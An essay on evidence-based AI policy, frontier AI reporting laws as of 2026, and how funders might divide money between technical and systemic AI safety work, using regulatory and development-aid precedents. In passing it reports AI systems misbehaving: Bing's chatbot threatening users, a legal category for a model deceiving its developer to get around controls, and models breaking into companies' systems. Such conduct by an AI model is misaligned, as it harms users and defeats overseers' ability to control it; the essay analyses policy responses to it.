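Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call evidence indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to get. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, whereas requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to introduce a reporting rule sooner, because the reports would supply some of the missing evidence.

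They also think existing research gives a distorted picture of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company worked on a fix but never published a report on the choices that had led to the chatbot's behaviour. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Testers can spot openly hostile statements about an ethnic group, but models that avoid such statements still describe different groups in subtly biased ways. A good record is weak evidence against unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. Most AI researchers come from a handful of countries, so they may overlook problems such as caste discrimination in India.

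Much of the research also depends on the industry it examines. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had worked for large technology companies or taken funding from them. This is a reason to want some research that the industry doesn't fund, though it doesn't show that the faculty's results are wrong. Casper and colleagues complained that five of the 17 people who wrote an earlier article with Bommasani had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The 2025 version discloses many such ties.

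Companies may prefer not to write down the dangers they find. Lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help an opponent win a lawsuit. If the law requires every developer to document dangers, a company can no longer protect itself by leaving them unrecorded.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation. Nine would require developers to register frontier models and to document:

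- the models' intended uses and basic facts such as their scale
- the company's own risk assessments
- risk assessments by independent outsiders
- plans to reduce the risks
- monitoring after release
- security measures
- use of computing power
- procedures for shutting a model down

The other six are a government institute to study AI risks, public and regulator access to the documents, power for courts to compare a developer's documents with its rivals', labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and prompt incident reports.

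### Where the two groups differ

Both groups want outside testing, more disclosure, monitoring after release and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, also supports disclosure. A key point of its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

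Bommasani's group and Casper and colleagues disagree more about how strict policy should be. Bommasani's group would encourage testing before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. Bommasani's group also wants disclosure duties to be proportionate and worries about relying too much on fixed thresholds for cost or compute. Casper and colleagues answer that the harm from a badly set threshold, unnecessary paperwork for a few companies, is negligible compared with the risks.

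They are right that a regulator shouldn't need proof of danger before asking for information. But they say much less about when the evidence would be strong enough for a substantive rule, and the threshold formula can help answer that. They quote Narayanan and Kapoor's view that estimating the probability of a disaster from very advanced AI isn't meaningful, because no past data exist. But a regulator who does nothing is still treating the probability as too low to justify acting. She may not need a precise figure. If the threshold is 4%, she only has to judge whether the probability is clearly above or below it. If reasonable estimates fall on both sides, better information could be very valuable.

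### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which calls for more evidence came from debates over AI and which from earlier disputes over tobacco and climate. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. Members of Congress used similar arguments in 2024 against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

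In both older cases, a lot of evidence already existed. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Exxon's own scientists had been forecasting global warming fairly accurately since the late 1970s, while the company publicly emphasised the uncertainty. Bommasani's group also cites both industries to warn that companies can misuse calls for evidence.

The precedents are less useful for judging whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because the evidence for that really is incomplete. Someone who honestly thinks the evidence is weak will sound much like someone who is stalling. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they support collecting the missing evidence, and what result would change their mind. Hiscott also notes that the comparison is limited because some leaders of AI companies emphasise the dangers of their own technology. She adds that they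 may do so partly to gain influence over the rules.

A demand for proof causes delay when the product stays on sale in the meantime, as cigarettes did. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay", but such a demand can protect people when a product needs approval before it can be sold. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence that the sedative thalidomide was safe. The company couldn't sell the drug in the United States until it had satisfied her, so her requests kept it off the American market. Elsewhere it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

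### When acting early goes wrong

Tobacco and climate are also cases where the warnings turned out to be right. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model of population, industry, food and pollution to warn that growth would end in collapse within about a century if trends continued. The Chinese missile engineer Song Jian came across related work in Europe in 1978. He and his colleagues then projected that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. In 1980, the government began limiting most couples to one child.

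Births per woman in China had already fallen from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade. Officials enforced the one-child limit with heavy fines and sometimes with forced abortions and sterilisations. In 1980 the government suggested that it might be able to change the policy in about 30 years. It took 35, even though births had fallen well below the level needed to replace the population long before then. Local governments had come to rely on the fines, which gave officials a reason to keep the rule. Historians disagree about how much the projections influenced the decision, since many leaders already wanted fewer births. Still, the case shows how much harm a government can do when it adopts a drastic remedy for a projected disaster without a way to notice that the projection is wrong.

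A mistaken AI rule could last for similar reasons. If governments required an expensive licence to train large models, today's biggest developers might lobby to keep the rule because it shut out competitors. But lawmakers have revised some AI rules before they fully applied. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one based on notices. Easy revision can also remove good rules. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that Colorado's new law drops important testing requirements.

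### The Montreal Protocol

Governments also acted on incomplete evidence when they agreed to protect the ozone layer, with much better results. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, rise into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Each chlorine atom survives the reaction, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

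Laboratory work supported the mechanism, but estimates of the damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16.5% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. No model had predicted this, and researchers disputed whether the cause was chlorine, the sun or changing winds. Research flights in August and September 1987 produced strong evidence that chlorine was the cause, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, about two weeks before the first results came out.

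The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol understood how CFCs could destroy ozone and had measurements showing that CFCs were accumulating, but they did not agree on how bad the damage would be. They also knew that some CFCs last for about a century, so waiting would make the problem harder to reverse. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion. On those figures, signing was worthwhile if the probability that CFCs were depleting ozone was above 21/3,600, or about 0.6%. Even if the agency had overestimated the benefits tenfold, a 6% chance that the theory was right would have justified signing.

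The protocol at first covered only five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. The treaty defined a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so governments could count tonnes at factories and ports without inspecting millions of refrigerators. The count was also a good proxy for the harm, because most CFCs eventually leak and do the same damage wherever they are released. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont made about a quarter.

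A short list of chemicals would not have been enough if production had moved to countries outside the treaty, so members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. The treaty's targets were narrow, but its designers had thought carefully about how the wider system would respond.

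The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak to stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. But the protocol required expert reviews at least every four years, starting in 1990. It also let members tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a large majority vote that bound every member without a new treaty, and they quickly used this power.

| Year of decision | Limit on the original CFCs in industrial countries |
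| --- | --- |
| 1987 | Half the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990 | None by 2000 |
| 1992 | None by 1996, with a few exemptions |

Scientists now expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by around 2066. They have also used air measurements to catch cheating that official figures alone would have hidden. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, even though countries reported almost no production. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

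DuPont's promise about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows a weakness of if-then commitments. In the 1970s the company promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. DuPont didn't specify what evidence would be enough, so it could decide for itself. In early March 1988 it still told US senators that the evidence didn't justify stopping. It announced a phase-out later that month, after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere.

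Climate policy has lacked most of these advantages. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, homes and farmland in every country, and in the 1990s there was no cheap replacement for most fossil fuels. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer estimated that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits, though such figures depend heavily on how one values harm to later generations. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew in 2011 without a penalty. Climate scientists have reviewed the evidence regularly since 1990, so regular reviews alone can't be enough.

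Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, and governments can count advanced chips to some extent. But there is no agreed list of dangerous ingredients, training compute is only a rough indicator of danger, and no harmless substitute does the same work. These differences make a production limit harder to design for AI and make gathering information first more valuable.

### What a reporting rule could be worth

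The rule in the earlier example costs $2 billion and would avert $50 billion of damage if the danger is real. A regulator who thinks there is a 3% chance of that shouldn't adopt the rule yet, because 3% is below the 4% threshold. She could instead require two years of reports from developers, at a cost of $50 million. The reports have an 80% chance of showing warning signs if the danger is real, and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm if it isn't.

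| What the reports show | Chance of this result | Chance that the danger is real, given this result | Best decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning signs | 12% | 20% | Adopt the rule |
| No warning signs | 88% | 0.7% | Don't adopt it |

The expected gain from requiring reports and then following the table is about $0.9 billion. Adopting the rule immediately would lose $0.5 billion on average, and doing nothing would gain nothing. The reports are valuable because they can change the decision, even though they prevent no harm themselves.

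The calculation assumes that the harm won't occur during the two years. If the regulator had started at 10%, adopting the rule immediately would be worth $3 billion and waiting for the reports about $3.6 billion. Waiting would then be better only if the delay reduced the rule's benefit by less than about 15%.

The value of the reports also depends on how honestly companies write them. In the 3% case, if companies concealed enough that the reports revealed only 20% of real dangers, the expected gain would fall from $0.9 billion to about $40 million.

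### What AI laws require in December 2026

In their February 2025 review, Casper and colleagues found that the United States fully met only one of their 15 goals, having a government AI institute. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. For the states, the comparison below draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

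| Law | Status | Disclosure | Incident reports | Independent checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Technical documentation and a summary of training content | Required | Outside testing of very capable models |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Within 15 days | No audit |
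| New York | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | The same, plus registration | Within 72 hours | No audit |
| Illinois | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Registration from 2027, safety framework from 2028 | Within 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. They reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has already opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois protects whistleblowers more than California does, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, a duty to mark AI-generated content has also applied since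 December 2 to systems that were already on the market, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with the law, including its own published safety framework, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. The fines are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. That is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face the heaviest duties. By contrast, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can restrict access to its model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

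The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. As Latham & Watkins summarise the Illinois law, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether a developer would have to report a similar attack could depend on how it interpreted that category. New York City's hiring audits showed that companies may disclose little when they judge for themselves whether a rule applies. A regulator trying to prevent rare disasters needs to hear about near misses, so a broader definition would probably be worth the extra paperwork.

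Europe's experience suggests that even compulsory reports can leave large gaps. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said in November that companies had reported incidents, but that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, which models they involved and which incidents happened in Europe. New York has set up a research centre to test models independently, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly.

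Congress hasn't passed a comparable national law. The original version of the main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision that would override only weaker state laws and would expand incident reporting. Industry representatives want one national standard because differing rules are expensive to follow, especially for small companies. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia replies that a three-year freeze on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI", and that states can test different approaches.

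Fiefia's argument works better for some questions than for others. Comparing states could show whether a 72-hour deadline produces more useful reports than a 15-day one, and whether auditors find problems that companies left out of their own reports. It won't show whether Illinois's audits make models safer, because developers usually release the same model across the whole country.

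## Dividing money and people between the two

Funders of anti-poverty work have argued over a similar choice for about twenty years. Some test specific programmes in randomised trials and pay for the ones that work. Others would rather help whole economies grow, which can't be tested the same way because nobody can randomly assign growth to countries.

Banerjee and Duflo (2009), in *The Experimental Approach to Development Economics*, use results from schools to argue for trials. Several programmes increased the time children spent in class, but an extra child-year of schooling cost $3.25 through treatment for intestinal worms, about $60 through an extra teacher and $100 through free uniforms. The charity that paid for the deworming had also been enthusiastic about uniforms. Economists have since disagreed about when and where deworming is worth its cost, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful.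 But differences this large suggest that a funder can gain more by choosing well among narrow projects than by adjusting how much goes to narrow work.

Trials can also change what an organisation does. Seva Mandir, an Indian charity, wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, but dropped the idea after a trial elsewhere showed that such pay could lead to teaching to the test. It paid teachers for attendance instead, and had them photograph their class twice a day with a camera that recorded the time. Teachers' absence fell from 40% to 20%, and pupils did better. Trials can include small institutional reforms too. In Kenya, smaller classes had no significant effect by themselves, but they helped when the school committee had training in monitoring the extra teacher.

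### Growth, which nobody can randomise

The economist Chris Blattman once said that the best investment anyone could make against world poverty was a large study of whether to give poor families chickens or cash. In *Randomizing Development*, Pritchett (2019) imagines explaining this to the leaders of Indonesia or Nigeria, who would take it as contempt. He finds that median consumption accounts for more than 98% of the variation in poverty rates across countries and years, which leaves less than 2% for anti-poverty programmes and everything else.

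The 98% figure is less impressive than it looks because the median and the poverty rate describe the same spread of incomes, so they would move together whatever caused the change. Pritchett is probably right that growth has lifted far more people out of poverty than charities have, but a funder also needs to know whether her money can cause growth.

Hillebrandt and Halstead (2020) tried to estimate this in *Growth and the case against randomista development*. They use Pritchett's example, in which the Ford Foundation gives $36 million to help create an Indian economic think tank, and India later adopts reforms that add $3.6 trillion to its output.

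| Assumptions | How much the gift raises the chance that the think tank succeeds | How much the think tank raises the chance of reform | Expected return per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | 50 percentage points | 10 points | $5,000 |
| Pessimistic | 10 points | 1 point | $100 |

By comparison, a well-tested programme that gives very poor families training, savings plans and a means of earning a living returns about $1.60 per dollar. Hillebrandt and Halstead also ran their model with assumptions less favourable to growth. They kept the pessimistic chances, replaced India's boom with a typical one, and compared the think tank with a malaria charity they considered about three times as effective as the anti-poverty programme. In this version, the think tank and the malaria charity were similarly effective.

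With the Indian figures, the gift beats a charity that returns $5 per dollar if the gift's overall chance of causing the reforms is above 1 in 20,000 ($180 million ÷ $3.6 trillion). Nobody can tell from experience whether such a chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The example also starts from a country that boomed and leaves out think tanks whose governments ignored them.

Some economists, including Banerjee and Duflo, doubt that anyone knows much about how to cause growth. Hillebrandt and Halstead reply that China, India and Vietnam changed their policies partly on economists' advice and then grew fast. They add that critics can't say both that such advice has no effect and that it is dangerous. But a critic can consistently believe that its effects are large and unpredictable. Some advice did seem to fail, as in Latin America's "lost decades", and a bad national policy hurts many more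 people than a bad trial.

### What a trial can show

A funder may not be able to predict from even a good trial what will happen somewhere else. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2017) accept that trials need few assumptions, which helps persuade people who distrust the researchers. But Deaton and Cartwright stress that the estimate applies only to the people in the trial, and that anyone who extends it to others must justify doing so. Deworming, for example, should do much less in a district where few children have worms. Deaton and Cartwright want researchers to find out why a programme works, which takes theory and other methods as well as trials.

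Banerjee (2019) argued in his Nobel lecture that researchers can generalise by running a series of trials, each building on earlier findings. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2019), which awarded the prize, described the early school trials as a way of splitting a large question into smaller ones that researchers could study rigorously. That helps if the answers to the smaller questions together answer the large one. Pritchett thinks they don't, because countries didn't get rich by collecting effective programmes.

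Ravallion warns that insisting on randomised trials biases what gets evaluated, because researchers pass over anything they can't randomise. Yet *An Introduction to the "Handbook of Field Experiments"* lists him among the sceptics and outsiders who have since worked on trials. *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution* (Ogden, 2020) says that the RCT movement has steadily adapted to its critics but seldom answered them directly.

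One of Pritchett's objections also applies to AI evaluations. In a passage Blattman reproduces, Pritchett calls the movement's success "entirely faith-based", because the movement attracted money by promising that evidence from trials would improve policy. Seva Mandir's cameras are a small counterexample. Funders of AI safety tests should likewise ask how often a test result has changed a developer's decision.

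### Does effective altruism neglect institutions?

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made a more political objection in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), a review of a book by William MacAskill, a leading figure in effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Srinivasan complained that it leaves alone the deep causes of misery, such as war, debt and the exploitation of workers, because it doesn't try to understand power. She also doubted that anyone could calculate the expected value of reorganising society. If she is right, people who rely on such calculations will tend to neglect that kind of change.

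Brian Berkey replied in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018) that, by their own principles, effective altruists should change institutions if that would do more good than buying bed nets. Critics who argue that it would do more good are disputing facts rather than principles. They could instead argue that people should pursue institutional change even when it does less good, but that is hard to defend.

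Berkey defends the principle of funding whatever does the most good better than he defends how people apply it. People can sincerely hold that principle and still underrate work whose benefits they can't estimate. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, suspect that people who concentrate on AI and the distant future do this. In their example, human rights violations weaken democracy, governments then fail to cooperate, and nobody can deal with a threat to civilisation. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as a misaligned AI system, and think it gets less attention because it is harder to model. They acknowledge that showing such a bias would take empirical research. They also give no probability for any of the steps, so a funder has little basis for accepting their comparison.

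Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, gave a partial answer in *Hits-based Giving* (2016). Holden Karnofsky wrote there that it was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the possible benefit was large enough. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries. A funder who thinks this way can pay for institutional reform without waiting for a trial.

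However, hits-based giving makes it hard to learn who is good at choosing grants. A funder who makes 20 independent grants, each with a 5% chance of great success, has a 36% chance of seeing none. If each grant has only a 1% chance, she still has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. People may even disagree about whether a grant did good. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes the argument over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some people think the grant sped up dangerous AI. Others think OpenAI would have raised the money anyway, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety.

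### What someone should have funded in 1800

Supporters of broad work often appeal to history, and the EA Forum's reference entry quotes three such appeals. Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel. Designing one would have been useless, but he could have helped by becoming a teacher or by opposing political and religious threats to science. Brian Tomasik imagines an altruist in 1800 who knows almost nothing of modern economics, physics or biology. He would probably have guessed wrong about which specific issue would matter centuries later, but might rightly have favoured peace and better institutions. Gwern Branwen describes an Englishman in 1500 who wants to save humanity from destruction and so spends his life studying the Devil.

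But an altruist in 1800 could also have paid to spread smallpox vaccination, since Edward Jenner had published his work on it in 1798. That would have been very targeted work, and vaccination eventually eradicated the disease. The Englishman's mistake was to pick a danger that didn't exist, whereas AI models have already broken into real companies' systems.

Ord's reply about new technologies depends on people being able to identify the dangers better than they could in 1500. He also points out that broad work gets tens of thousands of times as much money as targeted work. Suppose the benefit of each kind of work grows with the square root of the money spent on it. If broad work has 10,000 times the money, it would have to be 100 times as productive as targeted work at equal funding for an extra dollar to do as much good there.

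This argument counts against giving more to schools or science in general to reduce AI risk, but not against systemic analysis of AI, which few people do. A study of whether a liability law would make frontier developers wait for their safety tests is aimed at a specific danger, so in Ord's terms it is probably targeted work too.

### Where AI safety money and staff go

Published estimates usually divide AI safety into technical work and everything else, but that split is a poor guide to how much of the work is narrow. The estimates also can't be added together because they use different definitions.

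Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates how many people work at organisations devoted to AI safety. In a 2025 report commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens reviewed the field, though he says he made no serious attempt to measure spending. Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* gives rougher numbers from 2026 for a wider range of work, including defences against pandemics and better security at AI companies.

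| Source | Estimate | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McAleese | About 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022 | Full-time equivalents |
| Dickens | Technical research gets considerably more than policy work | His impression of spending by companies and philanthropists |
| Dickens | Getting safety policies adopted receives less than 10% of what research does | Quick estimates of funding, with technical and policy research combined |
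| Jason Green-Lowe, cited by Dickens | Three researchers for every advocate | People in AI governance, from LinkedIn data |
| Todd | Thousands reducing the risks, and more than 100,000 speeding up AI | Full-time workers |
| Todd | Tens of people | Work on questions such as gradual disempowerment and the treatment of digital minds |

By McAleese's count, the non-technical share of staff rose from a quarter to 45% in three years. Dickens could still be right that most of the money goes to technical work, because experiments on AI models need expensive computing power and engineers.

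Some large announcements also favour technical work. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million through a single call for technical safety research. That October, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience", but did not say how much would go to each. If 2% went to AI resilience, that would be $500 million, more than the $330 million Open Philanthropy had given to the whole field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff.

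The British government has funded both kinds of work. In 2024 its AI Safety Institute announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", with up to £200,000 per project in the first round. The research was meant to protect the institutions and infrastructure that AI affects, from problems such as deepfakes and failures of AI in finance or health care. The grants could therefore pay for a deepfake detector, which is a narrow intervention. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute, gave more emphasis to crime and national security, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million from several governments, companies and charities for research on keeping AI systems under control. The renaming and the new fund suggest a shift towards specific threats, but the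 systemic safety grants and the Alignment Project had different partners, so their budgets are weak evidence of the institute's priorities.

### Do funders prefer what they can judge?

A common explanation for the emphasis on technical work is that funders can judge its success more easily. Something similar happens in development aid. In The India Forum's *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, Deaton recalls a senior manager at a large foundation who admitted that the results of some trials had limited use and were sometimes probably wrong, but preferred trials because they were more rigorous than other methods. Pritchett, in *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend*, says that funders could see trials as an accountability device, since a charity had to prove that its programme worked before it got money. But he adds that aid had already shifted from growth towards specific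 programmes when hardly anyone was running trials.

The history of AI safety fits the explanation less well. Campos and Schiff trace the field's technical emphasis to two early research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Both thought aligning a very capable AI system was an extremely hard technical problem, and much of their work was so theoretical that nobody could measure its success. After ChatGPT made AI a political issue, Open Philanthropy and others quickly increased their spending on policy, although the results of policy work had not become easier to judge.

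Policy research also gets more money than policy advocacy, even though it is easier to tell whether a bill has passed than whether a report made a difference. Dickens suggests that one reason is that research has more prestige. American tax law also limits how much charities can lobby, and some funders want to stay out of politics. How easily results can be judged therefore probably explains only part of how funders divide their money.

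A funder can check whether she favors technical work because it is easy to measure. She can look at how she chooses between technical proposals whose results are hard to measure and nontechnical ones whose results are easy to measure. If she usually chooses research on how future models might conceal their abilities over a project that monitors when developers finish their safety tests, ease of measurement isn't what attracts her to technical work.

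### Why split the money at all?

Investors spread their money so that one failure won't ruin them, and they accept a lower expected return in exchange. A funder who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible has no such reason to split hers. To her, a project that will certainly save 100 people is as good as one with a 50% chance of saving 200. Dividing her money between them makes the result more predictable but doesn't save more people on average.

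A funder has a better reason to split her money between the two if returns diminish, which they usually do once a field's best projects have funding. In a very small field, returns may rise at first, since two researchers who check each other's work can achieve more than twice as much as one. Dividing a small budget among 20 topics could therefore leave every topic with too little to support a team. Splitting also lets her learn about work she would otherwise know nothing about.

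The field can do both kinds of work while most of its members specialise in one. Someone who is excellent at interpretability and mediocre at institutional economics should probably keep working on interpretability.

### Working out a split

Suppose a funder has 100 units to spend. She gives x to narrow work, which reduces risk by a√x, and the rest to systemic work, which reduces it by b√(100 − x). Here a and b describe how productive each kind of work is. The total is highest when one more unit would achieve the same in either:

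a / (2√x) = b / (2√(100 − x))

Rearranging gives

x / (100 − x) = (a/b)²

If a is 2 and b is 1, the best ratio is 4 to 1, so narrow work gets 80 units and systemic work gets 20. Now suppose the measure used for narrow work is only half as valid as she assumed, so each measured gain brings half the expected reduction in harm. Then a is really 1, and the best split is 50 to 50.

| Narrow / systemic | Total reduction if a = 2 | Total reduction if a = 1 |
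| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 / 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 90 / 10 | 22.1 | 12.6 |
| 80 / 20 | 22.4 | 13.4 |
| 50 / 50 | 21.2 | 14.1 |
| 0 / 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Choosing 80 to 20 when 50 to 50 would have been best loses only about 5% of the possible benefit, and so does the opposite mistake. Spending everything on narrow work loses about 11% if a is 2 and 29% if a is 1. The funder therefore doesn't need precise values of a and b, but she should be reluctant to leave either kind of work unfunded.

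The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If they follow a logarithm instead of a square root, the best ratio is a/b, which gives about 67 to 33. If they diminish very slowly, nearly everything should go to the more productive kind of work. The formula also assumes that the two kinds of work help independently. If an agreement between developers and technical monitoring are each useless without the other, the benefit is closer to the product of the two square roots, and an even split is best whatever the values of a and b.

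Her best split also depends on what other funders spend. Suppose they already give 300 units to narrow work and 20 to systemic work, and a is still twice b. With her 100 units the total is 420, and an 80 to 20 split of that is 336 to 84. She should therefore give 36 units to narrow work and 64 to systemic work, even though she thinks narrow work is twice as productive.

She can use the same model to estimate what information is worth. Suppose a is 2, but b is equally likely to be 0 or 2. If she can't find out which, she should treat b as 1 and expect a total of 22.4. If she could find out first, she would expect about 24.1, so it would be worth spending up to 14 of her 100 units to do so. She might learn enough for much less from a few pilot studies of developers' incentives, with predictions that someone can check within two years.

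### When to change the split

A funder can compare the best systemic proposal she rejected last year with the weakest narrow project she accepted, then compare the best narrow proposal she rejected with the weakest systemic project she accepted. If the rejected proposal looks better in either comparison, she should move some money toward that kind of work. This is a practical way to apply the formula without quantifying the value of either field as a whole.

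She should lower her estimate of a if safety scores rise but incidents don't fall, if developers respond to better safeguards by releasing models earlier, or if one pressure keeps causing failures in different places after each repair. She should lower b if an analyst's dated predictions turn out wrong, or if nobody able to act on the findings has used them after several years. A good analysis can also be a reason to move money to narrow work. For example, if an analyst notices that several developers rely on the same outside tester, the next grant may be best spent on checking that tester's machines.

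Expected deadlines also affect the split. Suppose a study would take five years to influence a law, and there is a 40% chance that this will be too late. Then b falls from 1 to 0.6, and with a at 2 the best split is about 92 to 8. But before adopting that split, the funder should look for systemic work that pays off sooner. Dickens, who thinks such deadlines may be short, recommends writing legislation and talking to policymakers over more policy research. Some technical research is also too slow, so a short deadline doesn't automatically favour the technical side.

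Moving money too quickly can destroy teams that took years to build. Since a moderately wrong split loses little in the example, a funder can usually wait for more than one disappointing result and then move perhaps 10 units a year. But if there is clear evidence that a safeguard or policy does harm, she should stop paying for it immediately. She should write down these conditions before she makes the grants.
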